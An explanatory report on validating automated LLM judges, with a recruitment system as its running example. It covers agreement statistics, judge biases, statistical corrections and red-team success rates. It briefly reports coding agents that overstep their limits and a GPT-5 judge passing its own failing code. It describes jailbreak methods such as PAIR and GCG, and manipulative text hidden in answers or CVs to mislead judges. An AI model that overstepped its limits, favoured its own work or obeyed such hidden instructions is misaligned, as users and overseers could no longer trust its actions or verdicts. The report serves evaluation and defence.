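| **Total** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

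The judge agrees with the recruiters on 940 of the 1,000 reasons, or 94%. But the provider wants to find the unsound reasons, and the judge catches only 20 of those 60. A program that answered "sound" every time would also reach 94% agreement.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement one would expect by chance, *P*ₑ, if both sides used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random:

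κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here, both labels would be "sound" by chance in 0.94 × 0.96 of cases and "unsound" in 0.06 × 0.04, so *P*ₑ is about 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that always answered "sound" would have a kappa of 0. If half the reasons had been unsound and the judge had called half of all the reasons unsound, 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

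*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same gap in real judges. Across the 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the average gap was only 10 points, so a reader cannot convert one figure into the other without knowing how common each label is.

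Kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is. Its chance term, *P*ₑ, depends only on how often each rater uses each label. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa can therefore count agreement as chance even when both raters choose the common label because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one type of file-reading violation, but slightly below zero on two other types. Those two were so rare in some tasks that a few disagreements pushed kappa down despite high raw agreement.

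The provider should therefore publish the whole table, or at least the share of unsound reasons the judge caught (33%) and the share of sound ones it wrongly flagged (2%). The first figure is based on only 60 reasons, so its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 46%. Adding reasons that recruiters consider unsound would narrow that interval far more than adding sound ones.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 automated judges with people on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. Agreement among the human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the judges reached a comparable level.

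### Order, length, style and self-preference

Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but systematic errors do not. Soumik measured several systematic errors in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using small sets of paired answers meant to be equally good. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring one kind of answer minus the share favoring the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the same kind.

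The order of the answers had almost no effect, with scores of at most 0.04. However, the two answers in this test were identical, which makes it easy for a judge to call a tie, so order may matter more when answers differ. Soumik cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to choose answer A whatever the content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that judges that handle images still vary widely in their sensitivity to order.

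Style had the largest effect. All five judges favoured answers with headings, bullet points or other formatting over plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Those four evidently favoured formatting much more than its usefulness to human readers would justify.

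Answer length affected the judges differently. Llama 3.3-70B favoured padded answers (0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Preferring the longer answer is therefore sometimes correct, which makes length bias hard to isolate in ordinary data.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality doesn't affect the comparison. On average,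 models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Self-preference persisted when the names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it only slightly. Removing the rubric also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to familiar features, such as style or reasoning habits. They also found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, although longer answers may have been more complete. Their check against doctors' opinions is unfinished, so it is not yet clear which judges were closest to expert opinion.

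Automated judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. In a programming experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 judged whether code passed particular tests, and the researchers could check its answers by running the code. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code that it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model.

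This may be partly because GPT-5's rare mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and to zero in the easiest. GPT-5 was also an extreme case. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and some judges showed no self-preference. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. Because no program could check the HealthBench answers, the study compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges.

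If the recruitment provider uses the same language model to write reasons and to judge them, the judge could be accurate overall and still miss the errors the provider most needs to find. Another model from the same supplier may not be independent enough, since Pombal and colleagues found similar biases within model families. In their tests, a majority vote by judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

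Better instructions can help with other errors. Soumik had judges score several criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and counted the result as a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 7.5 points, but only to 71% (kappa 0.55), the best result of any combination Soumik tested.

### When the outputs come from attacks

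Safety testers often use a judge to decide whether an attack has made a language model produce harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined how well judges do this. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to attack four models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B.

The researchers used five attack methods. Direct prompting repeated the plain request many times, while Best-of-N tried many randomly altered versions of it. PAIR used a second language model to rewrite the request. GCG searched automatically for text to add to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE used a judge's verdicts to guide that search.

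A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They rated each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through the company Labelbox, for a total of 6,642, although one passage in the paper gives 6,442. People considered 1,437 of the outputs (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so most of the labelled outputs were false alarms by StrongREJECT. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

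The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3). For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the topic of the request. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to direct prompting was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance is 50%.

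Agreement between judges did not show that they were right either. For several kinds of request, they were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with people. A panel of judges can correct errors that its members make independently, but not errors they share. These errors also affect comparisons between attacks. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

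People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. This selection also made the test unusually hard, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in it. Most attack attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and judges would probably do much better on those. The labels also counted a willingness to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, so a judge using a different definition of harm could be marked wrong. The four judges could barely distinguish real successes from convincing false alarms, but this does not mean that judges in general are no better than chance. The study also did not test the strongest current models as judges.

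For the recruitment provider, the main lesson is to validate a judge on the kind of output it will assess. High agreement on the reasons given for ordinary applications would not show that the judge works on applications that red-teamers designed to confuse the system.

### How much depends on the prompt and the model

An answer can also contain text meant to influence the judge. Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges against such manipulation, and used it to test 15 attack methods and eight defences. In one experiment, judges compared a good translation with a poor one that contained manipulative text. For one attack and three common prompt templates, the table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good translation.

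| Judge model | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 39% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 96% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 73% |

Changing only the prompt template raised Llama's failure rate from 7% to 73%. The Arena-Hard template worked best for Llama and worst for Mistral. A judge's test results therefore apply to the particular combination of model and prompt that was tested. If the provider rewords the prompt or the supplier updates the model, the earlier results may no longer hold.

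Choosing a specialised or more capable model did not reliably help. In another experiment, Li and colleagues measured how often an attack raised a single answer's score by more than any change in its quality could explain. This happened about 76% of the time on average, both for general-purpose models and for models tuned to act as judges. For GPT-5 the rate was 83%, but its scores usually rose only slightly. The measure counts small and large increases equally, so 83% does not mean that most bad answers passed. The translation comparisons have a different weakness, because their failure rates include mistakes the judge might have made without any attack.

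The failure rate under attack also varied by task. Judges failed to choose the better answer in 70% of comparisons of text summaries and 74% of code summaries, but in only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues think that subjective criteria such as fluency make it harder to distinguish manipulation from quality. None of the eight defences was best on every measure, and the one that blocked the most attacks also badly disrupted the scoring of answers that had not been manipulated.

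Some judges resist simple attempts to manipulate them. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' science answers with crude requests for a good mark and similar text, and Qwen 2.5 72B rejected more than 90% of these replacements. However, the replacements contained no real answer, whereas an applicant's hidden instructions would sit inside a genuine CV. The recruitment system and its judge would both read that CV, so the same instructions could mislead both.

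### A judge and a real examining committee

Automated judges can also be wrong when no one is trying to manipulate them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and GPT-4o marked them separately as an automated judge, using criteria from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis as a reference.

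| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 out of 100 | 88 out of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 out of 100 | 85 out of 100 |

The committee gave all three drafts less than the pass mark of 50, but GPT-4o scored them all comfortably above it. GPT-4o's scores were too high by different amounts for different drafts. The committee's marks were up to 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's differed by only 5, and its highest score went to a different draft.

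The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most over the use of legal provisions. The committee gave all three drafts 0 points out of 30, and GPT-4o gave each 28. The drafts cited provisions that were irrelevant, misapplied or, in some cases, non-existent. On language and style, the committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed on the scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Even the committee found the drafts plausible at first and saw the faults only on closer reading.

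The study shows that an automated judge may not mark as well as an expert, even with a rubric and a reference answer. But three drafts from one exam are too few to establish a general error rate, and newer models might mark them better.

### Where judges do well

The same researchers had much better results with narrower questions. They asked GPT-4.1 to extract formal facts from 101 procurement cases, such as when the appeal was filed and how much the appellant had paid. Its answers were correct about 98% of the time. The task was extraction rather than marking, but many useful questions for a judge similarly ask whether a particular fact appears in a document.

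Judges have also matched experts on well-defined criteria. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used them to label AI-generated scientific work for memorization, validity and structure. The judges' agreement with the consensus of five experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 respectively, within the range of agreement between individual experts. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies.

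However, an average can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on rating chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether the chatbot validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the user for help. Kappa averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the criterion and the judge.

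Finer distinctions are also harder for automated judges. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B grade science answers using the question, a reference answer and a rubric. It matched the human label for 76% of answers when choosing between correct and incorrect, but only 57% when choosing among five categories. Kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

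Automated judges tend to succeed when experts apply the criterion consistently and the judge can find the evidence in the text. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had to decide whether a legal provision supported an argument, which takes much more than finding the citation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the criterion may have been clear enough, but the outputs came from attacks and had already misled another judge. The programming results suggest that it also matters whose work is being judged, because GPT-5 passed its own mistakes even with an objective criterion.

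The recruitment provider could therefore replace the question "Is this reason sound?" with narrower ones, such as whether the requirement cited in the reason appears in the vacancy and whether the application supports each statement about the applicant. A judge can answer both by comparing texts. But the documents may not show whether a foreign diploma is equivalent to the required degree, so a recruiter should decide such cases or give the judge a definite rule.

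The provider should choose a judge from a different model family and compare its answers with recruiters' labels separately for each question. It should keep the prompt and model version fixed, and repeat the comparison if either changes. Even a judge that passes can give the wrong overall rate. In the table of 1,000 reasons, the judge marked 4% as unsound and the recruiters marked 6%. Over a year, that difference would amount to 2,000 applicants. The provider can use the recruiters' labels to correct the estimate.

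## Can human labels correct a judge's errors?

Recruiters' labels can correct the judge's overall rate if they show how often it makes each kind of mistake. In terms borrowed from medical testing, the judge's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it marks as correct, and its specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it marks as incorrect. The judge in the earlier table of written reasons had a sensitivity of 98% but a specificity of only 33%.

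### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose the provider finds a better judge, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, and this judge marks 900 of 1,000 reasons as sound. Those 900 include sound reasons that it rightly passed and unsound ones that it missed. If θ (theta) is the true share of sound reasons, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

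true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this judge, the corrected share of sound reasons is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or 86.2%. If 862 of the 1,000 reasons are sound, the judge would pass about 845 of them and 55 of the 138 unsound ones. That totals 900, which matches its 90% pass rate.

If the specificity is 40%, the same 900 passes give 0.30 / 0.38, or 78.9%. Over 100,000 applications a year, that would mean about 7,300 more people with an unsound reason. The raw score of 90% doesn't show which figure is right.

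*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to automated judges and shows that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With a judge that has 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity, raw scores are too high when the true score is below about 95% and too low when it is above. This judge would give a system that never wrote an unsound reason a score of only 98%.

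### Why the interval widens

The two error rates are also uncertain, because the provider has to estimate them. Suppose recruiters label another 250 reasons, drawn at random, and find 215 sound and 35 unsound. The judge passes 211 of the 215 (98%) and flags 21 of the 35 (60%). Because there are so few unsound reasons, the 95% interval for specificity is wide, from about 44% to 74%.

Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the corrected rate. Apart from small-sample adjustments, their margin is

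margin = (1.96 / *J*) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ )

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged outputs, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ correct outputs, and *q*₀ is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ incorrect ones. The correction divides by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, which gives ±1.9 percentage points for a plain score of 90% on 1,000 items. Dividing by *J*, here 0.58, widens that to ±3.2 points. The other two terms account for uncertainty in the error rates and widen it further to ±5.7 points, so the true share of sound reasons could be between about 80% and 92%.

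A judge that guesses has a *J* of 0, and no formula can correct its scores. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting *J* with its own interval before anyone relies on a corrected score. When *J* is low, Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with more caution, because switching to another formula often won't help enough.

The raw score's interval is narrower, but it is centered on the wrong value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

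However, the provider could get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and reporting only that recruiters found 215 of 250 reasons sound. That gives 86% with a margin of ±4.3 points, compared with ±5.7 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In every case, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone.

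### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the 250 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the finding that 86% of those randomly drawn reasons were sound. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that uses both pieces of information.

The provider first takes the judge's average over the large unlabelled sample, which is 90% of 1,000 reasons. It then compares the judge with the recruiters on the 250 labelled reasons. The judge passed 225 of them (211 sound and 14 unsound) and the recruiters passed 215, so the judge's rate was 4 points too high. Subtracting this difference gives

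90% − 4% = 86%

If the judge had passed 92% of the 1,000, the estimate would have been 88%. The correction works for any bias in the judge, because the labelled sample directly measures the net effect of the judge's errors.

The uncertainty has two parts, one for each sample:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human)/*n* + variance of judge/*N* )

where *n* is the number of labelled outputs and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. The first part is small when judge and recruiters rarely differ. The second shrinks as the judge marks more outputs, which costs little.

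If the judge is poor, the difference can vary so much that the method does worse than the labels alone. A later refinement therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ (lambda). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that, with a suitable λ, its variance is never larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone. For the recruitment judge and 1,000 unlabelled reasons, the best λ is about 0.62.

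The table gives the margins for the recruitment example, calculated from the counts above.

| Method, with 250 human labels | Judge marks 1,000 more reasons | Judge marks an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.7 points | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.8 points | ±3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.4 points | ±3.2 points |

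*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a strictly smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, so the ordering in the example is not a coincidence. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works under one kind of change between the labelled sample and the outputs under test. The better method therefore depends on whether the provider can label a fresh sample each time.

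### Why a judge cannot replace most of the labels

With 250 human labels, the margin in the table cannot fall below ±3.2 points, however many verdicts the judge gives. Without the judge, the provider would need about 460 human labels to reach the same margin.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a general limit on this saving. They first show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Their main theorem then says that ρ² is at most one half if

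0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ system's true score

Under that condition the factor is at most 2, so a provider that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many outputs the judge marks.

The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the human-labelled cases are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the method cannot use knowledge of which inputs the judge is more likely to get wrong. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.

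The most important condition in practice is how the judge's accuracy compares with the system's. The recruitment judge agrees with recruiters on 232 of 250 reasons (93%), while only 86% of the system's reasons are sound, so the limit of 2 does not apply. The looser limit that does apply is 2/ε, where ε (epsilon) is the judge's error rate divided by the system's. Here that limit is about 3.9, and the actual factor, 1.8, is well below it.

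Suppose the provider improves the system until 99% of its reasons are sound. To get past the limit of 2, the judge would have to agree with recruiters more than 99% of the time, and recruiters may not agree with one another that often. The better a system gets, the less a given judge helps to measure it. This problem is most serious for the strongest models, because every available judge may be weaker than the model under test. It also affects less capable systems with very low error rates, the kind regulators would most like to see.

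A judge can agree with recruiters most of the time and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. This would happen if most reasons were sound and the judge flagged a few reasons at random.

In 2024, Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings in human labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are current.

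The limit assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it, so it need not apply when judging is much easier. For example, checking that a requirement cited in a reason appears in the vacancy is much easier than screening the applicant, so a judge might be nearly perfect at it. Splitting the reasons into groups and sampling each separately can also help, though in tests by Dorner and colleagues this rarely improved on the same method without a judge by more than a factor of two.

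### Letting the judge decline

The methods so far correct an average, so the provider cannot use them to find which of the 100,000 reasons are unsound. An accurate average does not help an applicant who has received a false reason. Selective judging deals with individual cases by accepting a verdict only when the judge's confidence is high enough.

In the version that Jung, Brahman and Choi proposed in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. A provider could send the cases without a verdict to recruiters, although the method itself doesn't include that step.

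Asking a model for its confidence works poorly because the answers are usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator to simulate that annotator, and average the results. Confidence is low if the simulated annotators disagree.

The method sets the threshold using a calibration sample with human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and calculates an upper confidence bound on how often the judge disagrees with people among the cases that pass. It then relaxes the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the chosen limit.

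In one experiment, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with the human majority on which of two summaries was better, and allowed a 10% chance of missing it. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, each time with a different random calibration sample of 500 cases. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of the runs and gave a verdict on an average of 56% of the cases. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value gave a verdict on 90% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the runs.

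The guarantee covers only average agreement over the cases that receive a verdict, so agreement could be much lower for a particular group, such as applicants with foreign diplomas. It also counts all disagreements equally, so a judge that confidently passed every reason could meet a 90% target without finding any unsound ones. For this use, the provider would do better to set a separate target for the reasons the judge passes, such as at most 1% unsound.

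The provider also cannot use the share of unsound reasons among the judged cases as the overall rate. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with one another less often on the cases where the method abstained (82%) than on the others (90%). If the reasons it abstains on are also more often unsound, leaving them out makes the system look better than it is. The provider needs human verdicts on all of those reasons or on a random sample of them. At 56% coverage, checking them all would mean reviewing 44,000 reasons a year, which would take nearly 3,700 hours at five minutes each.

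### When recruiters disagree

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Sometimes a recruiter is careless, and a second opinion fixes the error. But if a vacancy does not say how to count half-time work, whether a rejection "for lack of experience" is sound may depend on how the recruiter interprets the vacancy.

A rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur with a single rater. Most labelling tasks still force raters to choose one answer. The paper compares these forced choices with response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

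Forced choices lose information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose recruiters must call a reason either sound or unsound, and 60% choose "sound". Perhaps 60% consider only "sound" reasonable and 40% consider only "unsound" reasonable. The same result would occur if 20% considered only "sound" reasonable and the other 80% would accept either answer and split evenly when forced to choose. In the second case, no recruiter would object to calling the reason sound. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers raters consider reasonable only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

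This affects which judge looks best, since judges and people may settle doubtful cases differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels could produce results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. The datasets contained no human response sets, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how people's forced choices related to the answers they considered reasonable. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be but don't establish its usual size.

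For the recruitment provider, indeterminacy can matter as much as sampling error. Suppose that 205 of the 250 labelled reasons are clearly sound, 30 are clearly unsound and 15 could be either. The share of sound reasons is then 82% or 88%, depending on how the provider counts those 15. Neither more labels nor a better judge would settle which figure is right.

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend writing the rule into the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. Where that is impossible, they suggest collecting response sets. If forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small subset can recover much of the loss. In their experiments, 100 cases worked almost as well as a full set. The provider might decide that a reason counts as unsound if any reasonable reading of the vacancy makes it false. That rule favours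 applicants, and another provider could defend the opposite rule, so the instructions for use should state the rule next to the score.

### The labelled sample must resemble the rest

Every correction described here uses the judge's performance on labelled outputs to infer its performance on unlabelled ones. That works only if the two sets are alike in certain respects, which depend on the method.

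Suppose an update to the supplier's language model lowers the true share of sound reasons from 86% to 70%, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 98% and 60%. The judge would now pass about 81% of the reasons. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with the old error rates, gives the correct 70%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts only 4 points and gives 77%, because there are now more unsound reasons for the judge to miss. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen with this kind of change in mind.

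But an update may also change how the system writes, which can change the judge's error rates. More fluent reasons, for example, might make false statements harder for the judge to detect. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that error rates can change even when the inputs are identical, so showing that this year's applications resemble last year's is not enough. It proposes checking whether the average error after correction is still zero on the new system's outputs. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or make no claim about the system's level of performance.

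Fiedler found large differences of this kind between models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A provider that used one set of labels to correct the scores for versions 3.1 and 3.2 of its system could make the same mistake.

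*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that pooling results from different subject areas can also hide substantial drift within a single area. Several judges in the paper looked reasonably well calibrated on pooled results, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. A correction that works on average across all vacancies may therefore fail for nursing posts.

According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), additional judges can replace human labels only under assumptions about how the judges' errors relate, such as independence. An audit based on random sampling doesn't need these assumptions, but every output must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The provider may check flagged reasons ten times as often as others if it weights the results accordingly, but it must include unflagged reasons in the sampling.

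The safest course is to draw the labelled sample at random from the same outputs that the published figure covers, and to draw a new sample after each significant update. Labelling 1,000 reasons a year would take recruiters about 83 hours. Red-team results need separate labels, because judges can fail in different ways on inputs designed to confuse the system.

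## What does a red-team report show about robustness?

Red-team reports usually give examples of failures and an attack success rate, and these need different kinds of evidence. Suppose the recruitment provider hires testers to try to make its system accept unqualified applicants. They submit 200 manipulated CVs, and the system accepts 40. Their report describes the five most striking cases and gives an attack success rate of 20%.

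### Examples and rates

Each of the 40 cases shows that a failure is possible. If the provider had claimed that manipulated CVs could not change a decision, one case would refute the claim, however the testers found it. Testers therefore don't need a sampling plan to show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

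The example still has to be genuine. Someone should check that the applicant lacks a listed requirement, that the system rejects the same CV without the manipulation, and that a real applicant could have done what the tester did. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so the testers should rerun the case and report how often the manipulation works.

The 20% is harder to interpret. Testers choose inputs they expect to work and abandon approaches that fail, so their 200 CVs do not represent any wider population. Another team might have reported 5% or 60% for the same system. To estimate how often attacks succeed, testers must define which attacks they mean and then sample from them.

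Even a well-sampled success rate applies only to attacks, not to ordinary use. If 2% of the 100,000 applicants manipulated their CVs and a fifth of those attempts worked, the system would wrongly accept 400 people a year. A red team can at best estimate the share of attempts that work. The share of applicants who try depends on their behaviour, and could rise quickly if a method spread online.

### What a success rate has to define

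Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only when the quantities behind them are worth comparing and the rates measure those quantities properly. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one. However large the trial, this result would not show that the new drug is better.

Their argument starts with a probabilistic threat model, which describes the attacks in enough detail to give a success rate a definite meaning. It has three parts.

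| Part | What it specifies | For the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses count as failures | The system accepts an applicant who lacks a listed requirement, but rejects the unaltered CV |
| Distribution of goals | What attackers want, and how common each goal is | Acceptance for applicants drawn at random from those the system correctly rejects |
| Conditions | What attackers know and can do | Applicants can read the vacancy but not the system's instructions, and can apply once per vacancy |

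Testers must next state which quantity they are estimating. An attack success rate is often the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that work, so testers who make several attempts at each goal must decide how to combine them. They could estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is relevant for an applicant who wants one particular job, or the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, which is relevant for someone applying to 50 employers that all use the system. Both quantities are reasonable, but they can differ enormously.

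Finally, testers need a practical version of the threat model. They use a human or automated judge as a proxy for the success criterion, and a list of base prompts (the requests before any manipulation) as a proxy for the distribution of goals. Complying with any base prompt must be a failure under the criterion. For the recruitment system, the base prompts are the unaltered CVs. If some of those applicants are qualified, accepting them is correct, and counting those acceptances as successful attacks would inflate the success rate.

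### Rates that cannot be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for the other. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to select the most promising one, and counted the attack as successful if that response passed the judge. The other method got only one response per request, so the figures do not show which method is more effective.

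Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no manipulation, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request, and for 83% of the requests at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on that model, and below 60% for many others. The judges differed, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, a sophisticated attack that needs 50 tries may succeed little more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

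Some of the base prompts in that comparison were also not clearly harmful, so a high attack success rate on them is little evidence about safety. Without any attack, the models were already counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the base prompts, and on more than 80% in some categories. One supposedly harmful request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The ten requests about political activities were meant to violate OpenAI's usage policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and two were clearly harmless.

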